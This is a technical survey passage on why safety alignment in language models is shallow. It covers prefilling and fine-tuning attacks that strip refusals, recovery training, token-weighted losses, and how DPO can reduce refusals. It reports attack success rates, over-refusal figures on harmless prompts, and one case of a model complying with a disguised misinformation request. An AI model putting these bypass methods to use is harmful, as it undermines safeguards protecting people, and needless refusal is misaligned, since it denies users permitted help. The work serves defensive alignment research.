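The divergence from the base model also rose at later token positions. As Qi and colleagues note, a higher divergence doesn't show whether a model has become safer, so the evidence for safety is the attack results. The model's resistance improved least against prompt suffixes, although the search for them maximized the likelihood of a compliant opening. Accuracy on knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed, and the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8 to 49.5.

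Two later studies repeated this training. Bach and colleagues found that it cut the success of prefilling on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 23.0 to 0.8 percent. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trained three models on harmful openings of exactly 50 tokens and then tested them on shorter and longer ones:

| Tokens supplied | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
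|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.8% | 1.3% | 7.1% |
| 50 | 9.0% | 4.2% | 13.5% |
| 75 | 13.2% | 20.6% | 22.0% |
| 100 | 20.9% | 29.0% | 22.6% |

Llama-2-7B-Chat failed 75 to 84 percent of the time when trained on plain refusals instead, so recovery training helps a great deal at every length. But it helps less when openings are longer than those in training. Qi and colleagues didn't observe this limit because they trained on openings of up to 100 tokens and tested only up to 40. Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no refusal phrase, which may overstate the harm.

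### A loss that protects the first tokens

Further training can also easily remove shallow alignment. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples with the ordinary log loss. The share of harmful responses rose from 1.5 to 22.4 percent after two gradient steps and to 87.9 percent after six. The chat model's predictions differed most from the new data at the first tokens of the harmful answers, so those tokens had the highest loss and the largest gradients. The model's predictions also changed most at those positions.

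Recovery training gave little protection against this attack. The other remedy is a different fine-tuning loss, which multiplies the ordinary gradient at position t by a weight:

w_t = 2 / (1 + r^β_t), where r = p_new(token) / p_original(token)

At the start of fine-tuning, the ratio r and the weight are both 1. As the new model makes a token more probable than the original model did, the weight falls, and a larger β_t makes it fall faster. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. If the probability of the third token in a harmful answer rises from 0.01 to 0.1, its weight drops to 2/101, or about 0.02, and training on that token nearly stops. After the same rise at the thirtieth token, the weight is still 0.89.

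After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat was 4.6 percent with this loss, compared with 88.9 percent with the ordinary one. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9 and 81.6 percent. When Llama was trained on useful tasks instead, the constraint lowered its score on dialogue summaries only slightly, from 51.7 to 50.1, but lowered its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 41.7 to 37.4 percent.

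The constraint's success is further evidence that much of the safety in these models depends on the first five tokens. The constraint is a suitable defense for a company that lets customers fine-tune a model through its own service, but anyone who has the weights can use the ordinary loss instead.

### Small gradients for predictable tokens

A refusal in the training data may be hundreds of tokens long, and every token contributes to the log loss. Lyu and colleagues explain why training might still change mainly the first few. They start by assuming, as an idealization, that after some position in the response, the base model gives every next token of the training text a probability above 1 − ε, for a small ε.

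The model computes a score for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores barely change the probabilities. If the target token's probability is 0.05, raising its score lowers the loss at a rate of 0.95 per unit, but at a probability of 0.99 the rate is only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues bound the sensitivity of the probabilities to the scores by √(2ε). If the sensitivity of the scores to the weights is at most a constant C, the gradient of the late probabilities with respect to the weights is at most C√(2ε).

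A gradient step therefore barely changes the late predictions. The model remains about as confident in them as the base model, with a slightly larger ε, and the same reasoning applies to the next step. For a fixed number of steps and a small enough learning rate, they prove that the late predictions stay close to the base model's throughout training. The proof covers both log loss on refusals and direct preference optimization.

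They then measured the probabilities that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B give to the actual next tokens in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The average probability rose sharply after the first positions, as the argument requires, but leveled off at around 0.5 instead of approaching 1. With ε = 0.5, the sensitivity bound is 1, which holds for any softmax output, so the theorem gives no useful bound at the measured probabilities. At a probability of 0.5, the loss still falls at a rate of 0.5 per unit of score, about half the rate for a very unlikely token, and a long refusal has many more late tokens than early ones.

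Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the data support only a soft version of their assumption, but note that 0.5 is a high probability for a single token when several wordings would do. A better reason to think the late gradients could still be small is that gradients from different examples can cancel. The average gradient of log loss with respect to a token's score is the model's probability for that token minus the token's frequency in the data. Suppose half the refusals continue "I cannot" with "help" and half with "assist", and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. Each example has a sizable gradient, but the average is zero. Late gradients would then be small on average wherever the base model's token probabilities match the token frequencies in the refusals, even if no single token is predictable. The measured probabilities don't show how close that match is.

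Even large gradients late in a refusal would not teach a model to recover from a harmful opening, because the preceding text would still be a refusal. If the data contain only refusals, the loss includes no predictions that follow harmful text, so training affects the model's behavior after such text only through shared weights. For plain refusal training, this gap in the data explains the success of prefilling more directly than the size of the gradients does. Lyu and colleagues also found that inserting harmful text midway through a refusal can make the rest of the response harmful, even though the response began safely.

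### Expected harm as a running forecast

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyzes a different objective. Instead of imitating written refusals, the model writes its own responses, and training minimizes

λ × (expected harm) + KL(model ‖ base model)

A judge scores the complete response for harm between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of this score. The KL term keeps the model close to the base model.

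Let h_t be the expected harm of a response given its first t tokens. This forecast starts at the average harm before the first token and ends at the actual harm after the last. On average the next forecast equals the current one, since the current one already includes any predictable change. Young defines the harm information at position t as the average squared change in the forecast at that position. Added up over all positions, these amounts equal the variance of the harm.

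For example, suppose a response consists of an opening and a continuation. The opening refuses with probability 0.9, in which case the harm is 0. Otherwise, the continuation is harmful with probability 0.8. The forecast starts at 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and moves to 0 after a refusal or 0.8 after any other opening. The harm information of the opening is 0.9 × 0.08² + 0.1 × 0.72² = 0.0576. The continuation affects the harm only after the 10 percent of openings that don't refuse, so its harm information is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016.

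Young's main formula gives the gradient of expected harm as a sum over positions:

gradient = sum over t of the average of Cov(h_t, ∇ ln p(y_t | y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

The covariance is over the choice of token y_t, and the average is over the model-generated text before it. A position adds to the gradient only if different tokens there lead to different forecasts. In the example, the derivative of the log probability with respect to the log-odds of refusing at the opening is 0.1 for a refusal and −0.9 otherwise, so the covariance is 0.1 × 0.8 × (−0.9) = −0.072. For the log-odds of a harmful continuation, the average covariance is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016.

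| | Opening refuses 90% of the time | Opening refuses 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Harm information, opening | 0.0576 | 0.0063 |
| Harm information, continuation | 0.016 | 0.0016 |
| Size of the gradient, opening | 0.072 | 0.0079 |
| Size of the gradient, continuation | 0.016 | 0.0016 |

In both columns, a response that gets past the opening is harmful 80 percent of the time. As the model learns to refuse at the opening, the gradient that could correct the continuation falls to a tenth of its earlier size. A batch of 100 sampled responses would then contain about one from which the model could learn to recover. The gradient for the opening shrinks almost as much, but remains four to five times as large as the gradient for the continuation. Learning to refuse at the opening therefore slows all further learning from harmful responses, including at the opening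 itself.

### Whether shallow alignment is optimal

Young argues that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to this objective, so better optimization or more data would not change it. The argument uses a harm horizon, the first position after which nothing in the response can change the harm. Beyond the horizon, the harm information and the harm gradient are exactly zero. This leaves only the KL term, which favors the base model's predictions.

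The conclusion depends on the horizon, the point in a response after which later tokens can't change the judge's verdict. A softmax gives every token some probability, so any continuation can follow the opening, and the horizon can be at the opening only if the judge ignores everything after it. Usually a model that has written "Sure, here is" can still decline, and recovery training shows that models can learn to do so.

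When the continuation still matters, the optimal solution is not shallow. By a standard result, the objective is lowest when each response has its base probability multiplied by e^(−λ × harm), rescaled so that the total is 1. Suppose the base model refuses at the opening 10 percent of the time and its other responses are harmful 80 percent of the time. With λ = 5:

| | Base model | Optimal model |
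|---|---|---|
| Refuses at the opening | 10% | 35% |
| Continues harmlessly | 18% | 63% |
| Continues harmfully | 72% | 1.7% |
| Chance of harm after an opening that doesn't refuse | 80% | 2.6% |

Most of the change is in the continuation, which accounts for 0.94 nats of the KL divergence, compared with 0.23 for the opening. This agrees with another of Young's theorems, by which the divergence at each position is, for small λ, at most proportional to the harm information there. Under this base model, the harm information is 0.144 for the continuation and 0.0576 for the opening. The theorem implies a shallow optimum only if the opening mostly determines the harm.

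That theorem also averages the divergence over the model's own responses, whereas Qi and colleagues measured it on harmful answers from another model. The optimal continuation in the example differs from the base model's by 1.45 nats. If 1 percent of the model's own responses reached this continuation, it would add only 0.0145 nats to the average. The average divergence late in the response can therefore be small even for a model that recovers well from a harmful opening.

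The weaker claim that a shallow model can be very close to optimal holds up better. If the model opens with a refusal 99.9 percent of the time, leaving the continuation 80 percent harmful raises the objective by only 0.0024 compared with the best continuation. Correcting the continuation would therefore barely improve the objective, and training may well stop before that happens. Young acknowledges that the gradient shows where training applies pressure, not how the model behaves, and that the base model may already be safe or harmful at later positions.

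### A penalty for failing to recover

Young's proposed remedy adds a penalty to the objective. It draws openings from an outside distribution Q, such as a collection of partial harmful answers, and penalizes the model at each position for the probability that its next token is not a recovery token, such as "Sorry". At position t, the penalty has weight μγ^(t−1), with γ at most 1. Because the openings come from Q, the penalty remains even when the model stops producing them itself.

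For positions beyond the harm horizon, Young derives the optimal probability of a recovery token:

log-odds of recovery = base model's log-odds + μγ^(t−1)

If the base model would recover with probability 0.01 at some point in a harmful answer, a penalty with μ = 5 and γ = 1 raises this to 0.60. With γ = 0.99, the penalty adds only 1.85 to the log-odds at position 100, which gives a probability of 0.06. The penalty must also be larger where the base model is less likely to recover. Raising the probability from one in a million to one half requires adding 13.8 to the log-odds. The formula weighs the penalty and the KL cost equally on each outside opening. In the objective as written, the KL term weights openings by how often the model itself produces them, so the pull toward the base model should be weaker on rare harmful openings, and the actual shift should be larger than the formula predicts.

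Young presents the penalty as a theoretical basis for the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues. Both get their openings from outside the model, but their losses differ. The penalty is linear in the probability p of a recovery token, so its gradient on the log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p), while the gradient of log loss is 1 − p. When p is 0.01 and the model has most to learn, these values are 0.0099 and 0.99, a hundredfold difference. Log loss on a full refusal also trains the words that follow the recovery token, whereas a single recovery token satisfies the penalty, and a response that continues with "Sorry" or "I" may still go on to help.

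### How the two explanations differ

Lyu and colleagues attribute weak gradients on late tokens to those tokens being predictable, while Young attributes them to those tokens not affecting harm. The two explanations make different predictions for a long refusal with varied wording that the base model predicts poorly. Log loss has sizable gradients throughout such a refusal, because it trains the model to match the wording. Expected harm has no gradient after the opening if every continuation is equally safe. A model trained with log loss could therefore differ from the base model late in its refusals without being any better at recovering.

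Bach and colleagues offer a third explanation, which would apply to any training text. Early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so the weights that affect them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term. The number of tokens that the base model favored over the chat model declined with position on harmless prompts too, from about 30 to 25, compared with 45 to 35 on harmful ones. Part of the pattern may therefore come from training on conversations in general.

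To some extent, all three explanations treat the gradient at each position as separate from the gradients at other positions, but a real model uses the same weights at every position. Training on the opening can therefore make later predictions safer or less safe, and none of the theorems determines which. Recovery training avoids this uncertainty by including the later positions in the loss.

### Refusals with written reasoning

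If a model reasons about a request before answering, the first tokens no longer determine whether it refuses. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning on responses that first explain whether the request is harmful. They trained three base models with each method, using 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 harmless ones. They tested the models on StrongREJECT, which presents harmful requests directly or in simple disguises such as role play; WildJailbreak, which has 2,000 adversarial prompts that are more varied; and XSTest, which has harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

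| Model and training | StrongREJECT attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | XSTest needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoned | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, plain | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, reasoned | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, plain | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoned | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |

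Reasoning greatly reduced needless refusals. For two of the models, it also made simple disguises succeed much less often. On the more varied attacks, only Gemma clearly improved, and by less than 6 percentage points. The reasoning can also be wrong. In one example, the Llama model reasoned that a disguised request for misinformation was safe and then complied.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that reasoned training spread the refusal signal more gradually over the layers of Llama and Qwen, instead of concentrating it in the middle ones. A model could compute a refusal across all its layers and still do so only at the first token, so this finding doesn't show that refusal extends further into the response. Their safety tests changed the prompts but did not start the responses with harmful text, so they don't show whether the models would recover from such an opening.

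*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how training affects different token positions in models that reason before replying. It used reinforcement learning to train models that write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. The reward depended on whether the decision matched the known nature of the conversation. Training changed the predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and had much less effect on the reply. A few tokens were still decisive, but they came later in the output.

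The decision works like a refusal token with reasoning in front of it. When Ma and colleagues forced the decision to be "refuse", the reply was safe every time, even before training. When attacks were spread over several messages, an average of 66.3 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's responses were safe with the instructions alone and 90.4 percent after training, compared with 75.9 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations. Training also raised needless refusals on XSTest from 8.0 to 20.4 percent. As with a refusal token, the protection depends on users being unable to write the decision themselves.

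## Training on preference pairs: rankings, margins and lost probability

Refusal fine-tuning raises the probability of a written refusal, but its loss doesn't include the harmful answer. A preference loss compares two responses to the same prompt, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, after a person or another model has labeled the one they prefer. The loss falls as the model scores the preferred response further above the rejected one. The best-known example is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023.

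Each label records a choice between two responses, so the theory for two options covers the ranking within a pair. The model can still rank a pair incorrectly when the loss is close to its best value. Even with a correct ranking, the model may not produce the intended behavior, because training can move probability from both responses to a third one. These two failures have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the other.

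### From a reward to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from reward-based training such as RLHF, which maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is the model before preference training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give the derivation in a few lines. As with Young's objective for expected harm, the best possible model is a reweighted version of the reference model:

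π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, assumes that people prefer response w to response l with probability σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute, but it cancels in the difference between two rewards. The log loss on the label is then

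DPO loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l)/π_ref(l))])

The loss depends on the model only through the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios, so dividing both responses' probabilities by a thousand leaves the loss unchanged.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives a preferred refusal and a rejected response a probability of 0.10 each:

| | Reference | Model A | Model B |
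|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred refusal | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Rejected response | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| All other responses | 0.80 | 0.949 | 0.75 |
| Difference between the log ratios | 0 | 3.91 | 1.39 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.517 | 0.626 |

Model A has the lowest loss, although its preferred refusal is only half as likely as before. The freed probability of 0.149 went to responses outside the pair, which the loss doesn't measure. If those are other refusals, the shift does no harm, but they could also be harmful answers. Model B has a higher loss than Model A, even though it doubled the probability of the refusal and halved that of the rejected response.

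Lowering the loss further doesn't solve the problem. A log loss of 0.01 on a complete refusal means the model gives that refusal 99 percent of the time. But the DPO loss in the example can also reach 0.01 when the refusal's probability falls to 0.001, if the rejected response's probability falls to about 10⁻²³. Probabilities that small are normal for responses of a few dozen tokens.

### Displacement on a single prompt

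Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of the preferred response while the preference loss improves. Earlier work had blamed it on limited model capacity, long responses or interference between many training examples. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) removed the last two by training on one prompt at a time with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The models first had a round of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

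| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

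When the preferred and rejected answers were opposites, the notable gains in probability went to other spellings of the preferred answer, such as "yes" in lower case. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign. When the two answers were similar in meaning, probability often moved to answers with the opposite meaning, which they call catastrophic displacement.

Their explanation starts from how a model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list, and a token's score is the inner product of its list with the hidden embedding. A gradient step on a pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. Any other token's score then changes in proportion to the inner product of its list with that difference.

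For example, suppose the lists differ in a single number that measures negation, with 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". Preferring "No" over "Never" gives a difference of 2 − 3 = −1. A step of size 1 therefore changes the scores by −2 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains on both. Training also adjusts the tokens' own lists, which raises the score of "No", so whether displacement occurs depends on which effect is larger.

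For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the preferred response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score means the responses are more similar, and it predicts more displacement. The derivation assumes that training can set each hidden embedding freely, and it replaces a set of coefficients with 1, so the evidence for the score is mainly experimental. In the experiments, the pairs in two general preference datasets were ranked by the score, and models were trained separately on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the preferred responses lost more probability as the score increased, and they gained probability when the scores were lowest. The number of edits needed to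 turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then used DPO to try to make two models refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench. A judge model identified the refusals, which were preferred over other responses, and a reward model broke ties. Training on these pairs instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Training for helpfulness often makes a model less safe, but the models received no such training here that could explain the drops.

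For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, like the pair "No" and "Never", so the label only ranked one refusal above the other. Pairs of two non-refusals also contributed to the drop in refusals. The refusal rate fell when Razin and colleagues trained on either type of pair alone.

Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores prevented the drop and increased refusals. They adjusted the scores for length because a long rejected response tends to raise them. Keeping up to 15 percent of pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Adding the ordinary log loss on the preferred response also prevented the drop, though it raised the refusal rate less. No displacement occurred when they used human-labeled responses from a variety of models.

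Because filtering discards at least 85 percent of the data, it may be better to collect suitable pairs from the start. The retained pairs mostly contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, so a developer who wants more refusals could collect pairs of that kind. Razin and colleagues also point out that DPO often works well for general instruction following, where displacement may be mostly benign. A model that already refuses an unsafe request has much more room to get worse than one asked for a poem, a request with many good answers.

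A later paper, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), argues for keeping the difficult pairs rather than filtering them out, and for changing how training uses them. Its method, MixDPO, adapts curriculum learning, which orders training examples by difficulty. On UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B, MixDPO did better than two losses modified to counter displacement, including DPO with an added log loss. That comparison measured general alignment performance, so it doesn't settle what to do with pairs of near-identical refusals.

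### Why the loss leaves other responses free

The KL penalty in reward-based training covers every possible response. Pipano and colleagues prove that penalizing changes only to the responses in the preference data leads to the same DPO loss. A model that solves only the problem with this weaker penalty can therefore have the same DPO loss as one that solves the intended problem.

Solutions to the weaker problem can make both responses in a pair less likely. Let t be a response's probability divided by its reference probability, π_ref. The KL penalty adds π_ref × t ln t for each response, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. When the sum covers all responses, lowering some probabilities raises others, and the total penalty is lowest when every probability equals its reference value. When the sum covers only responses in the data, probability can move to other responses without adding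 to the penalty. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those in the pair, the solution gives both responses in the pair at most 37 percent of their reference probability. This condition nearly always holds, because the data usually contains only two responses per prompt and leaves out an enormous number.

Pipano and colleagues replace t ln t with (ln t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. The new loss, SquaredPO, works like DPO with a β that grows as a response becomes less likely. If the refusal's probability in the example stays at 0.10, SquaredPO reaches a loss of 0.517 once the rejected response falls to 0.03, while DPO reaches it only at 0.002. Halving the refusal's probability also lowers the score difference by twice as much as under DPO. In their tests on summaries of Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO. They claim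 only that their condition on the penalty is necessary for preventing displacement, and similar embeddings could still lower the preferred response's probability.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a related explanation for displacement, which is that DPO's implicit reward isn't normalized over responses that training never sees. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that the lost probability in a 410-million-parameter model went to outputs in which the model was already confident. Training on many pairs can add to the problem. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), an update on one pair also raises the probability of responses similar to the preferred one, and updates from different pairs can interfere. The consequences depend on how many good responses exist. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference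 Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO tends to hurt performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct.

### What a low preference loss guarantees

The DPO loss does come with a guarantee, but for a narrower target. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, define contextual preference accuracy as the share of comparisons in which training has raised the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference model. They apply the standard theory of log loss to show that

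shortfall in accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess loss)

This is the same square root as for a refuse-or-comply decision. Model A in the example has perfect contextual preference accuracy on its pair. Wills and colleagues state that both responses may lose probability and that the measure doesn't establish that the model generates better text.

The excess loss here is measured against the best function of the prompt and both responses, which DPO may be unable to reach with a model of any size. DPO gives each response one score, so the score differences must add up. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 73 percent of the time. A 73 percent preference corresponds to a score difference of 1. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, A must beat C by 2, which predicts 88 percent instead of 73. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best compromise predicts about 66, 66 and 80 percent. All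 three rankings are correct, but the loss stays above that of the best function. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, any set of scores gets at least one pair wrong. Wills and colleagues measure this mismatch and separate it from the errors that a larger model or more data could reduce.

### When the reference model prefers the rejected response

Raising the preferred response relative to the reference model doesn't always put it ahead. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, examine this difference . Let δ be the log probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The optimal model of reward-based training satisfies

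δ_optimal = δ_reference + (reward difference)/β

The optimal model therefore ranks the pair wrongly, or at best ties it, whenever δ_reference is at or below −(reward difference)/β.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.20, so δ_reference is −3. If the reward difference is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the optimal δ is −1, and the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one. The DPO loss on the label still falls from 0.693 to 0.598. Yang and colleagues call the set of models with δ between δ_reference and 0 the undesirable solution space. These models have a lower loss than the reference model but still rank the rejected response above the preferred one.

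They conclude that DPO and reward-based training are equivalent only if the reference model never falls below the threshold. However, they concede in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign of δ. They argue that the methods differ because the DPO loss on a label keeps falling as δ grows, while reward-based training stops at a finite value, but whether this difference arises depends on the labels. A reward difference of 0.2 means that people prefer the first response 55 percent of the time. If the data contain both labels in that proportion, the average DPO loss is lowest at δ = −1, the same wrong ranking as in reward-based training. If the pair appears with only one label, the DPO loss has no minimum, even when the reference model ranks the pair correctly. The condition is therefore better read as a test of whether the shared optimum ranks a pair correctly than as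 a test of equivalence.

Training can also slow down before it corrects a ranking. The DPO gradient for each pair is scaled by σ(−β(δ − δ_reference)), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as δ rises. With β = 0.1, this factor is still 0.43 when δ reaches 0 for a pair with δ_reference = −3, but only 0.009 for a pair with δ_reference = −47.

Large gaps are common. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5 percent of preference pairs violated their condition. The standard deviation of δ_reference was about 47, while the reward difference divided by β averaged only 0.20. But the 45.5 percent doesn't measure how often the model behaves badly, because δ compares two exact texts, and a longer text usually has a lower probability whatever its quality.

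Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), the proposed remedy, requires the preferred response to gain on the rejected one by an additional margin, which is larger when the reference model gives either response a low probability. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, a judge preferred CPO's responses to a baseline's 32.6 percent of the time, compared with 28.9 percent for DPO. CPO's advantage grew when the reference model was first made worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. With 20 percent of the data used this way, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.6 percent for CPO and 17.2 percent for DPO. These tests measure helpfulness, and the margin still applies only to the two responses in a pair.

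### Pairs that every model scores almost equally

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove a negative theorem about preference losses and H-consistency, the guarantee for a restricted family of models. They assume that, for any pair, some model in the family ranks it correctly, and that one model gives every response the same score. They also assume that, for any ε above zero, some prompt has two different responses whose scores differ by less than ε in every model of the family. Near-synonymous responses are the natural example. They call this last assumption equicontinuity, though it is weaker than the usual property of that name.

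The proof uses a dataset that compares only two responses, with every label favoring the second. Their scores differ by less than ε = 0.01 in every model. Some model ranks them correctly, so the lowest attainable error is 0. A model that gives them equal scores has an error of 1, because the target loss counts a tie as choosing the first response. With β = 1, this model's log loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. No model in the family can have a loss below ln(1 + e^(−0.01)) ≈ 0.688, so its loss is within 0.005 of the best. As ε shrinks, the excess loss approaches zero while the error stays at 1.

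Therefore, any bound on ranking error that depends only on the excess loss and holds for every distribution must allow an error of 1, however small the excess is. The theorem concerns the worst-case distribution, and the pair in its proof is chosen to suit the family of models, so it implies little about a dataset in which most pairs differ clearly. Ranking near-synonyms wrongly also rarely matters for behavior, since either response would do. The error matters when the model barely distinguishes two texts that differ in effect. This might happen with instructions that are identical except that one gives a safe dose and the other a dangerous one.

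The abstract of *Mind the Gap* makes a stronger claim, that minimizing the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. In the proof, only the excess loss goes to zero. The loss itself stays near 0.69, which would show a developer that the model had learned nothing about the pair. Log loss divided by ln 2 bounds the error here too, so an average loss of 0.1 allows at most 14 percent of pairs to be misranked. The bound of Wills and colleagues doesn't conflict with the theorem either, because it measures excess loss against all possible functions, and by that standard the excess loss in the proof is 0.693.

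The theorem also excludes families in which a model's scores can be multiplied by any factor, since that would widen every nonzero difference beyond ε. Mohri and Zhong rely on such scaling for a positive result. With finitely many pairs and consistent labels, a network that ranks every pair correctly can scale up its scores until the loss approaches zero. Fine-tuned models with small permitted changes are probably closer to the networks in the negative theorem, whose scores are limited, than to the unlimited networks in the positive result.

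### Margins and differences in meaning

If every model in a family separates every two responses by at least a margin γ, and some models separate them by exactly γ in either direction, a guarantee returns. For DPO, and without minimizability gaps, Mohri and Zhong prove that

excess ranking error ≤ excess loss / (βγ)

With β = 0.1 and γ = 5, an excess loss of 0.02 allows an excess error of at most 4 percentage points. But a continuous network can't satisfy this condition if it prefers one response on some prompts and the other response on others, because the score difference has to pass through zero in between.

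They therefore move the margin into the loss, which becomes −ln σ(score difference − γ) when β = 1. A pair now needs a score difference of γ to reach the loss a tie had before. The new bound adds a term for the family's inability to meet the margin. In the one-pair example with γ = 0.7, this term is at least 0.994, so the bound still allows an error of almost 1. The soft margin doesn't rule out the failure in the proof. In practice, it keeps a stronger gradient on pairs the model ranks correctly by only a little.

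A fixed margin demands the same separation from paraphrases as from opposites. Mohri and Zhong's structure-aware version, SA-DPO, uses a margin of τ times the difference in meaning, which they measure with text embeddings from another model. With their setting of τ = 3.4, two near-paraphrases at a distance of 0.02 get a margin of 0.07, and two responses at a distance of 0.5 get 1.7. They compared it with DPO and with SimPO, which has a fixed margin and no reference model, by the share of test pairs ranked correctly:

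| Training data and test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct responses | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, similar responses | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, distinct responses | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, similar responses | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

The gains are small except on the most ambiguous pairs. PairRM, a ranking model, ranked SA-DPO's generated responses above DPO's for 58.5 percent of 200 prompts. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 52 to 65 percent, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

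A smaller experiment fits the explanation less well. On 100 pairs of near-identical responses, DPO stopped at a loss of 0.17 and SA-DPO reached 0.003. Mohri and Zhong attribute the difference to the relaxed margin, but plain DPO has no margin to relax. SA-DPO also separated the responses more, by a score difference of about 6.3 compared with 1.7 for DPO, even though it should tolerate synonyms.

None of these tests recorded the absolute probability of the preferred responses. A larger margin can add to displacement, because a model can meet it by making the rejected response even less likely. In the first example, lowering the rejected response's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 increases the margin without restoring any of the refusal's lost probability.

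### Separate losses for refusing and unlearning

Preventing lost probability requires a term that depends on the refusal alone. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) split the preference loss into two such terms. Their loss, DOOR, is

−ln p(refusal | prompt, start of a harmful answer) − (2/β) ln σ(−β ln(π(harmful)/π_ref(harmful)))

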